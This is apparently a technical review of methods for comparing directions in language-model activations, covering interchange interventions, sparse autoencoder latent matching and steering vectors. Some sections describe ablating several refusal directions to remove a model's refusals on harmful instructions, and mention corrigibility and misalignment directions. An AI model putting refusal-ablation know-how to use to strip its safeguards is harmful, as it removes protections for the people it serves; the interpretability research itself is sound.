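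### Swapping one coordinate

A swap, or interchange intervention, copies the value along a direction from a source prompt into the model's run on a base prompt. Unlike ablation, it uses only values that the model itself produced. If the activations are h′ for the source and h for the base, the base activation becomes

h + u(u·h′ − u·h)

Do the same with v, and measure the distance between the two resulting output distributions, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Call the average distance over many pairs of prompts D(u, v). For scale, repeat the comparison with a random direction r in place of v:

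S = D(u, v) / D(u, r)

A score near 0 means v replaces u almost perfectly, and a score near 1 means v replaces u no better than a random direction does. A swap along a random direction usually changes very little, so D(u, r) is roughly the size of u's own effect. If u has hardly any effect, S is mostly noise. The score between two split-half estimates of u shows what to expect from a true match.

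A low score can still arise from two separate variables. Let Δ now stand for h′ − h, and let g be the gradient of the log-odds between two answers, which records how fast they change with each coordinate. For small changes, the swap along u shifts the log-odds by about

(g·u)(u·Δ)

The first factor is how much a change along u affects the output, and the second is how much the prompts differ along u. If Δ = (2, 1) and g = (1, 2), swapping either coordinate alone shifts the log-odds by 2, half of the total shift of 4, even though the two directions are perpendicular. Testing other pairs of prompts, with a different Δ, would distinguish the two directions.

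### What it takes to show one variable

The swap comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. A researcher writes down the algorithm with named variables, matches each variable to a part of the network, and makes the same swap in both. If the outputs agree for every swap, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each agreement as evidence for the proposed algorithm.

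Early versions of the method swapped whole neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended it to arbitrary directions and introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions from the effects of swapping them.

One of their examples is a tiny network that computes "p and q". With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units are

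h = p·(0.94, 0.34) + q·(−0.34, 0.94)

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose that p is false and q is true in the base input, and that both are true in the source. Giving the base input the source's value of p should change the answer to "true". Swapping the first hidden unit gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54. Swapping along (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88. The two directions have a cosine of 0.94, but only the second carries p.

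Even perfect accuracy can leave it unclear which variable a subspace carries. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another, and found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace could be split into two parts that stored the identities of the two words. In a network that judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation (both equal or both unequal), the subspace for "the first pair is equal" did not split this way.

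To conclude that u and v carry one variable, one would want swapping along u to give the same outputs as swapping along v, with agreement about as close as that between split-half estimates of a single direction. The prompts should include cases where rival labels disagree, and the outputs measured should include more than the behaviour of interest. For harm and refusal, that means asking the model about danger as well as counting refusals. If u and v are far enough apart, one can also take u's value from one source prompt and v's from another. If the model then behaves as though a request were harmful but acceptable, it has two variables.

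A single variable may also occupy a plane that contains both u and v. Neither direction would then pass a swap test alone, and the right test is to swap the whole plane. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) adds that any graded verdict depends on the similarity measure, the interventions sampled and the way the results are summarised.

### Independent refusal directions

Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the other's coordinate unchanged at that layer. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether this holds deeper in the model. They searched for a direction that controls refusal and is perpendicular to the usual difference-of-means direction, then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful instructions. In later layers, however, ablating either one weakened the other's expression.

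They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if, at every layer tested, ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged.

Because the definition uses cosines, it can count two directions as dependent even when neither coordinate influences the other. If h = (3, 4), ablating the second coordinate leaves the first at 3 but raises the activation's cosine with the first axis from 0.6 to 1. This should rarely matter in thousands of dimensions, where one direction usually accounts for little of the activation's length. Comparing the coordinates themselves would avoid the problem.

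Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that were independent of the difference-of-means direction and of one another. Each affected refusal more than random vectors did, though the directions found later had weaker effects. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating several of them together removed more refusals than ablating one, with diminishing returns after four. Ablating difference-of-means directions from several layers together gave no such improvement.

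They also found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. A cone here is the set of all mixtures of a few perpendicular directions that use no negative weights, and each mixture has to affect refusal both when researchers add it and when they ablate it. The weakest mixtures worked less well as the number of dimensions grew.

They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. I don't think the cones or the independent directions establish that. Suppose that five coordinates each equal 1 on a harmful prompt, and that the model refuses whenever their sum is above 4.5. Adding any mixture r from the cone raises the sum. Ablating r, scaled to unit length, changes the sum from 5 to

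5 − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅)²

which is at most 4, so the model stops refusing. Ablating one axis leaves the other four coordinates alone, and ablating several lowers the sum further. This toy model has a five-dimensional refusal cone, independent coordinates and effects that add up, but it decides with a single number.

Real models are surely messier than the toy model, but this reading is hard to exclude because of how the directions were chosen. As Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge, they optimised all of them on the same targets, which may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. The search rewarded different ways to produce the same outputs, whether or not those ways involved different concepts. It is therefore safer to describe the directions as several routes to one behaviour. Evidence for several concepts would have to come from other outputs, such as answers to the question about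 danger that Zhao and colleagues used. To look for a common decision variable, one could ablate the direction that later layers read (the sum, in the toy model) and see whether all the other directions stop working.

### Redundant copies

If a model refuses whenever either of two coordinates is high, and a harmful prompt raises both, the model will still refuse after either one is ablated alone. Researchers who ablate only one coordinate at a time therefore can't distinguish this case from one where neither coordinate affects refusal. They also need to ablate both together.

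*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a real case, with attention heads rather than directions. In one example of the task, Mary and John go shopping, and John then hands a drink to someone. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, correctly fills in "Mary", the name that appears only once, and a few heads do most of the copying. A backup head contributes 0.07 to the logit difference between the names in the intact model, and 0.21 when the main heads are removed.

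Compensation of this kind can occur because ablating a signal also reduces opposition to it, without any backup component switching on. Ahmad and colleagues studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The study then examined 81 later directions that these neurons could influence. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed linearly with the strength of the neurons' signal, and for 52 of those the slope was negative. These 52 directions counteract the signal all the time, so ablating the signal also reduces their opposition.

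If u adds 4 to the log-odds of an answer and a later neuron always subtracts half of u's contribution, ablating u lowers the log-odds by only 2. This correctly measures u's total effect but understates its direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions linked to words about truth and falsity, so this kind of cancellation may be less common for other directions.

### A shared later mechanism

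Two directions can also have equal effects because they feed the same later mechanism. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three refusal vectors, one computed as a difference of means and two learned through training, in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that reproduces at least 85% of the steering effect.

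The circuits were nearly the same. Any two shared about 90% or more of the connections in the smaller circuit, and the circuit for one vector reproduced most of the effect of another. Random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

This helps explain how vectors with low cosines can have similar steering effects, but it doesn't mean the directions represent the same variable. Different variables can have the same effect, just as a smoke detector and a pull handle can set off the same fire alarm. Each connection in these circuits also carries one component's whole output to another, so two different signals could travel along it. An output that depends on only one of the signals would let us tell them apart.

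### Pathways the model does not normally use

A swap may succeed by a route that the model never takes on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that turns a number x into three hidden values and then back into x:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first hidden value has no influence on the output. The second would have some, but it is always 0. The third passes x on. Now swap from an input x′ into an input x, first along u = (0, 0, 1) and then along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

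along u: h = (x, 0, x′), so y = x′

along v: h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), so y = (x′ − x) + x = x′

The two directions are perpendicular, yet swapping along either one gives the same output for every pair of inputs, so S is 0. But v has no component along the coordinate that passes x on. The swap along v takes the difference between the inputs from the first hidden value, which doesn't affect the output, and adds it to the second, where no ordinary input produces a signal. Ablation doesn't distinguish u from v either, since ablating either one makes the output 0.

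Makelov and colleagues then tested for this effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, so swapping in the opposite position should make it prefer the wrong name. They used DAS to learn one direction for this position in the hidden layer of an MLP and another in the residual stream. They then repeated each swap without the part of the direction that later weights ignore. For the residual stream, this was the part ignored by the three main heads that copy names. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. The figures in brackets are the share of prompts where it chose the wrong name.

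| Location | Learned direction | Without the ignored part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer | 46.7% (4.2%) | 13.5% (0.2%) | −8% (0.0%) |
| Residual stream | 140.7% (74.8%) | 127.5% (63.1%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and swapping the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction an interpretability illusion. They acknowledge that the MLP might instead hold two signals about position that normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely, partly because they found equally effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual stream direction passed the same checks, and they recommend working in the residual stream.

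### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that ordinary inputs also vary along dimensions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction may well include some of those dimensions.

The test rejects some good directions, including u in the toy network. The part of u that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector from x′ = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the swap produces only 20% of the intended change.

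That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The swap formula assumes a unit vector, and after rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one, the swap gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the calculation shows the opposite. The same test also passes v, because the output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, and swapping along that combination transfers everything that affects the output. The toy network is therefore no evidence that the test rejects good directions. The general point about ignored dimensions doesn't depend on this example.

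They also read the MLP result differently, as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the swap changed the model's choice on only 4.2% of prompts. They point out that the percentage reduction can be large even when nothing important changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model's preference for that name has halved, but it still makes the same choice.

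However, GPT-2's average preference was stronger than that, at about 33 to 1, and reducing the log-odds by 46.7% would bring it to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large reduction for one component, since circuits often have several that contribute to the same signal.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument about a second experiment, on factual recall. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that passes may do no more than produce the answer it was trained to produce.

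The two teams agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task and also found that swaps worked well in the residual stream (70% accuracy) and hardly at all in the MLP (4%).

### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, build on the comparison with the whole activation. If an activation is split into perpendicular directions, the effects of swapping along each direction add up, to first order, to the effect of swapping the whole activation. In the toy network, swapping along u or v changes the output by x′ − x. Swapping along the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, changes it by −(x′ − x), so the total is x′ − x. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only when swapping along the other directions has a combined effect of the opposite sign, which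 can happen without the direction isolating the concept any better.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the training objective, which in DAS usually rewards larger effects without limit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along a sentiment direction trained this way in the last state before the output had three times the effect of swapping the whole state. When they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of the whole-state swap, most of the excess disappeared.

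That state is part of the residual stream, so working in the residual stream is not a complete safeguard. Makelov and colleagues' residual stream direction had a larger effect (140.7%) than swapping the whole activation (123.6%). Two learned directions may have equal effects because the same objective pushed both to the same level. A comparison of u and v should therefore also report the effect of swapping the whole activation.

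Directions computed without training can have the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small network in which adding a difference of means turns class B into class A. One of its units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Natural examples of class A include (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the unit outputs zero on both. Adding the mean difference (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to the class B example (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. It is the only active unit in this case, so the network's class A output depends entirely on a unit that natural class A examples never activate.

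Whether an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim being tested. It doesn't undermine a claim about the model's output if its unnatural part has no effect on later layers. But an effect may appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives class A when a separate context value is below 0.75, and class C when it is between 0.75 and 1. Without the intervention, class C can appear only when the context value is above 1. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions take activations from natural ones, and repeating the interventions in varied contexts. Two directions that give the same results for every swap in one set of prompts may still give different results in another.

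## Matching sparse autoencoder latents to each other and to supervised directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions in an arbitrary order. Latent 12 in one SAE therefore has no particular relation to latent 12 in another, even if both SAEs learned the same directions. Researchers have to decide which latents to compare before they can ask whether two latents represent the same concept.

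### Pairing latents

The simplest rule, nearest-neighbour matching, pairs each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Several latents can then share one partner. One-to-one assignment uses each latent only once and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find.

Nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one assignment can disagree when one SAE has two latents where the other has one. Suppose a₁ has cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 with b₁ and b₂, and a₂ has cosines of 0.8 and 0.2. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with b₁. One-to-one assignment pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, because those cosines add up to 1.1, compared with 0.9 for the other pairing. Latent a₂ then appears to have no good match. Such disagreements seem to be rare in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues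 (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the resulting sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%.

Researchers often count two directions as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. That is far above chance, even after accounting for the search over many candidates. The largest of F random cosines in d dimensions is about √(2 ln F / d), or 0.16 for 16,384 latents in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. But two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, and each has only 49% of its squared length along the other. Matching by a cosine threshold also isn't transitive, so A can match B and B can match C without A matching C.

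A stricter rule also compares the encoder vectors, since two latents can write the same direction but activate on different texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) call a latent shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same latent, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

Some researchers match directions by the absolute value of their cosine, which ignores the sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how this can go wrong in a toy model. One feature's matched latent pointed the opposite way, so steering along it pushed the output below zero, where the model's last step clips it. The measured effect was exactly 0, although the latent matched well apart from its sign.

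### How many latents match across random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP in the language model Pythia 160M. They trained both on the same text in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. The two SAEs shared just 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

The cosines between partners had two peaks, one for latents with a close counterpart and one for latents with none. The 0.7 cut-off is therefore less arbitrary than if most pairs fell near it. An unmatched latent can still be meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its assigned partner had a cosine of 0.10 with it and an unrelated explanation. When nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of the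 latents in a typical one had no match in any of the others. The lack of a counterpart in a second SAE is therefore weak evidence against a concept.

Match rates also depend heavily on how researchers train the SAEs, so they don't measure how many concepts a model has. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap after longer training, and less in larger SAEs and in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents for each token. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, and under 2% of the latents passed the strict test. Penalising large weights raised this to about 35% of the latents that remained in use, but in one setting it left only 1,699 of 16,384 in use. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in smaller TopK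 SAEs on the same layer of the same model, 64% of latents had a decoder match in both of two other seeds. Without the penalty, Jedryszek and Crook found matches for under 10% of latents even by the more lenient decoder-only test.

### Why some latents fail to match

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the others. A latent reappeared in another SAE if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent there. About half of the latents (52%) reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The latents that rarely reappeared were active less often, typically on word fragments or punctuation. Removing them from the SAE's reconstruction did less damage than removing stable latents, even though the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower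 activity.

The unstable latents hardly ever reappeared individually, but the main directions of the unstable group in one SAE approximated the unstable group in another well. Their decoder vectors effectively spanned about 60% of the residual stream's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the model uses some multidimensional regions, which each SAE divides up differently. Two latents from different seeds could then fail to match even though both SAEs had found the same region.

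One experiment used activations generated from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Different choices of axes within the plane can't fully explain that result. With four evenly spaced vectors in a plane, every direction in it is within 45 degrees of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.71. The SAEs must have had few latents in the plane, or latents that mixed in directions from outside it. In GPT-2, the shared region is so large that some overlap is inevitable, because a random vector has on average 60% of its squared length in any region with 60% of the dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence supports one mechanism but doesn't show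 that it accounts for every unstable latent.

They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable latents largely disappeared, yet automatic explanations of the remaining latents could still score well. Whether a latent reappears therefore has to be checked directly, even when its explanation scores well.

Lim and colleagues looked for properties of a single SAE that predict which latents will match. The best predictor was crowding, a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowding alone distinguished stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent is active. Latents with close neighbours matched more often. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated latents to be more stable, because there are fewer similar directions that an SAE could learn instead.

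Crowded latents are unlikely to have matched just because the other SAE had many vectors in the same region. When Lim and colleagues rotated the other SAE at random, crowding no longer predicted matches. Matched latents were also active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had correlations of at most 0.03.

Lim and colleagues take the second check as evidence against the shared-subspace explanation. But they ran it on matched latents, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues were mainly explaining unmatched ones, so both could be right. Lim and colleagues suggest that isolated latents may be accidents of initialisation, but this is still a guess. They also point out that being active on the same tokens doesn't show that two latents play the same causal role.

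### Carrying an ablation from one SAE to another

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, directly tests the causal role of latents in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which output one vector for each image patch. Li removes a latent at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and records how every output vector changes. Li then repeats this with the latent's one-to-one match in an SAE trained from another seed.

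This method subtracts only what the latent adds, its activation z times its decoder vector d, unlike ablation by projection. It changes nothing on patches where the latent is inactive, so the test depends on the encoder as well as the decoder.

If δ is the change in the output from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the output error is

ε = Σ|δ′ − δ|² / Σ|δ|²

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. If the two changes are equally large, this requires a cosine of at least 0.875 between them.

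In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 latents from each, and paired every sampled latent with its match in each of the other four. That gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Setting | Both cosines above 0.7 | Pass the output test | Share of the high-cosine pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 512 | 304 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 1,338 | 1,057 | 79% |
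| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 2,016 | 1,790 | 89% |

In these settings, a high cosine was necessary but not sufficient. No pair with either cosine at or below 0.7 passed, but 208 pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2 met the 0.7 rule even though their ablations had clearly different effects.

As a control, Li copied each SAE and swapped the encoder vectors among the copy's latents, leaving the decoder vectors unchanged. Each latent then had a decoder cosine of 1 with its counterpart in the original but was active on different patches. All 640 pairs failed in every setting. Two latents can therefore have a perfect decoder cosine and still behave quite differently.

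Much of the gap between the 0.7 rule and the output test follows from what each latent adds at its own layer. Let c be the decoder cosine of a pair, ρ the cosine between their activations over all patches, and r the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. Applying the formula for ε to the contributions z·d and z′·d′ instead of the outputs gives

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

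For given c and ρ, the layer error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². For the error to be at most 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if both latents are always active together. To predict which pairs would pass, Li fitted a correspondingly high cut-off, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71.

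The tolerance of 0.25 is a choice, and a looser one lets more pairs pass. But even when Li doubled it to 0.5, fewer pairs passed in each setting than the number of pairs with both cosines above 0.7.

Predicting the output test's result from the layer error was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for the fitted cosine rule. Li found eight pairs for which the layer error kept giving the wrong prediction across several sets of images. In six of them, the latents differed too much at the layer but had similar effects on the output, because the later layers reduced the difference. In the other two, the latents were similar at the layer but had different effects on the output. One of these pairs had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement held on a further set of new images. Two latents can evidently add almost the same vectors and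 still have different effects, though this seems to be rare.

Li also tried replacing a latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE, in case one SAE had split a latent that the other kept whole. This hardly helped the pairs with low cosines. At layer 6 of DINOv2, for example, only 2 of 2,048 passed. The second SAE has enough decoder vectors to build any direction, so it must have lacked latents that were active on the right patches in the right amounts. If the same is true of language models, unmatched latents from two SAEs may span a common subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues argue, and still not be interchangeable.

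It is unknown whether this is true of language models, but the output test would be straightforward to run on one, with next-token predictions as the output. Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, and those at layer 6 had an average of 552 latents active on each patch, which is a lot for a method meant to be sparse. Li also added the layer-error rule after seeing the main results, although the rule kept its advantage on new images and a new sample of latents.

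### One direction and many latents

A supervised direction for a broad concept may have no single counterpart in an SAE. A direction for animals, for instance, could correspond to separate latents for dogs, horses, birds and so on. Suppose it is the sum of k perpendicular decoder vectors of length one, rescaled to length one itself:

v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / √k

If a supervised direction v points along the sum of k orthogonal latent directions of equal length, its cosine with each of them is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two latents, 0.58 for three and 0.2 for 25. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore reject every latent when k is three or more, even though the cosine between v and their sum is exactly 1.

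The other criteria also separate v from the individual latents. On a text about horses, v gives a positive score and the dog latent is inactive, so the two disagree as detectors. Ablating d₁ alone leaves most of the animal direction in place. These are reasons to distinguish "animal" from "dog", but not to conclude that the SAE has missed the concept of an animal.

However, a match with a weighted sum of latents needs its own baseline. An SAE usually has many more latents than there are dimensions, so some weighted sum of them will equal almost any vector. Even if 16,384 latents pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, a vector unrelated to any of them would have a cosine of about 0.5 with the best weighted sum of its 25 nearest latents. With 25 latents chosen in advance, the cosine would be about √(25/768), or 0.18. Choosing latents by the texts that activate them is therefore better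 than choosing them by their cosine with v. The refusal experiments described earlier used latents chosen by their activity, which makes their close reconstructions more meaningful.

### Why running a steering vector through an SAE misleads

A supervised vector can't be matched to SAE latents just by feeding it into the SAE's encoder and seeing which ones become active. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) gave two reasons for this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their main example was a mean-difference vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B.

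Researchers train SAEs on ordinary activations, which differ from steering vectors. Ordinary activations contain large components that hardly depend on the text, and the encoder learns offsets that cancel them. For latent 4888, the activations' contribution is strongly negative on average, and an offset of about +86 roughly cancels it. Computing a steering vector by subtracting one mean activation from another removes the constant component, but the encoder still adds the offset.

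Mayne and colleagues showed how much this matters by running a vector of zeros through the same SAE. It activated latent 4888 at 89, compared with 95 for the corrigibility vector, and four of the five most active latents were the same for both. The corrigibility vector's decomposition therefore mostly reflected the SAE's offsets. Scaling up the steering vector doesn't help, because it can't restore the constant component that the subtraction removed.

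Second, latents can't have negative activations, but a difference between two groups can include negative amounts of a feature. Of the latents active on either set of extraction prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. These should have negative coefficients, but the SAE sets them to zero.

It can also report an unrelated latent in their place. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Latent 3517 has a cosine of −0.82 with latent 14004, so it became active in the decomposition even though it was hardly ever active on the prompts. Someone reading the decomposition would have concluded that corrigibility involved more of latent 3517, when it involved less of latent 14004.

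Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the original activations and subtracting afterwards. If z̄ⱼ⁺ and z̄ⱼ⁻ are latent j's average activations with and without the concept, the mean difference is

v = Σⱼ (z̄ⱼ⁺ − z̄ⱼ⁻)dⱼ + (difference in average reconstruction error)

The decoder's constant offset cancels, and the coefficients can be negative. They left testing this for later work. The approach could fail because of the last term, the part the SAE doesn't reconstruct, which is missing from the list of latents but may help steer the model.

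### Detection and steering compared

One can test latents and supervised directions on the same task instead of comparing their vectors. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues did this for 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from written descriptions of the SAE's latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. For the supervised methods, they used 72 examples with the concept, written by a language model, and 72 without it.

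The mean difference was among the best methods for detecting a concept, and the SAE latents did worse than it at both detection and steering. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues scored steered replies on whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and a poor result on any of the three lowered the overall score.

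A latent and a mean difference with the same label can therefore differ in what they detect and how well they steer. Part of the difference may come from the label, because automatic descriptions can be too broad or wrong. To account for this, Wu and colleagues added a version that chose, for each concept, the latent that best separated the training examples. This makes the comparison fairer, but the SAE is still limited to one latent, which is a disadvantage when a concept is spread over several.

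*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) relaxed this restriction. It tested concepts with many instances, such as animals, countries and days of the week, and used up to 16 latents for each. It also scored the variety of the output, so that a method couldn't succeed on animals by mentioning only lions. On a scale from 0 to 2, averaged over all concepts in Gemma-3-1B, the selected latents scored 0.99 and a single mean difference scored 1.04, no real difference given the spread. The results for days of the week cover all four models.

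| Model | SAE latents | Single mean difference | Affine subspaces | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.77 to 1.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.76 to 1.84 | 1.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.75 to 1.81 | 1.86 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.70 to 1.72 | 1.80 |

Except on Gemma-3-1B, the latents and the mean difference score about the same, and both score well below the affine subspaces. Each affine subspace is a set of up to 16 directions centred on the concept's average activation instead of on zero.

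The centre seems to matter a great deal. In Gemma-3-1B, moving activations towards random points around the concept's average scored 1.39 across all concepts, not far below the 1.54 to 1.59 of the affine methods. The random points did much worse in the other models, so the directions matter there too. Appapogu and colleagues gave the SAE latents no centre, so the benchmark doesn't show that the latents' directions are worse than those of the affine subspaces.

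The near-tie with the mean difference may depend on how Appapogu and colleagues steered. They blended each activation with a sampled point instead of adding a vector to it, because simple addition made the output repetitive. A mean difference may do better with ordinary steering on a concept that is either present or absent. The study didn't test detection, so it doesn't affect the AxBench finding on detection. For steering, using several latents seems to remove most of the SAE's disadvantage against a single mean difference, but prompting remains hard to beat in all but the smallest model.

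### Image and text latents for one concept

Decoder cosine can also miss pairs of latents that represent the same concept. Models such as CLIP map images and captions into one space, where an image and its caption should be close together. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on the image vectors and another on the text vectors. They paired latents across the two SAEs by how strongly their activations correlated over matching images and captions, without using the decoder vectors.

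One such pair was active on baseball. Its activations had a correlation of 0.67, but its decoder vectors had a cosine of only 0.58, so the usual cut-off would have rejected the match. A pair active on police officers had a cosine of 0.50. In all four models tested, even most pairs with correlations above 0.8 had clearly different directions.

This would explain why a single SAE trained on both images and text often learns two latents for one concept. If the image and text directions have a cosine of c, the best single direction for both lies halfway between them and misses a fraction (1 − c)/2 of each one's squared length. At a cosine of 0.58 that is 21%, so an SAE with spare latents reconstructs its inputs better by using a separate latent for each direction.

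Lee and colleagues found that pairing the latents by correlation helped with both retrieval and steering. When they used the latent activations to match images to captions, the correct caption came first 16.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the best SAE trained on both images and captions. They also steered image vectors towards an object by finding the latent most active on captions that mention it and adding the decoder vector of the paired image latent. This retrieved pictures of the object more reliably than the other methods.

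The steering result shows that the paired latents correspond, but not that they are interchangeable, because each image was steered with an image direction. A test of interchangeability would add the text latent's own vector to images, much as Zeng and colleagues did with mean differences. The image and text SAEs were also trained separately, so seed dependence may account for some of the distance between the directions. Pairing latents from two image SAEs in the same way would show how much of the distance comes from the difference between images and text.

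## Persona and misalignment directions across traits and fine-tuned models

Character traits are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. People who call someone calm often call them reliable too, so a direction for one trait may partly represent the other. Similarly, safety researchers have fine-tuned copies of the same model on different kinds of harmful data, and they disagree about whether the copies all became misaligned along the same direction.

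### How persona vectors are made

A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait, the target model's mean activation on answers that express the trait minus its mean activation on answers that suppress it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. From a short description of the trait, a language model writes five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. It also writes 40 questions meant to elicit the trait and a scoring guide for a judge model. The target model answers 20 of the questions under both kinds of prompt to supply the activations for the vector, and the other 20 are for validation.

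Chen and colleagues tested whether a vector captures its trait mainly by steering with it, which changed how strongly the model expressed the trait. They also found that narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's activations along these vectors. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested persona vectors as detectors, using system prompts written to elicit different amounts of a trait. Scores along the vector rose roughly linearly with the intended amount, although frequent refusals may have made the vectors for some traits less faithful.

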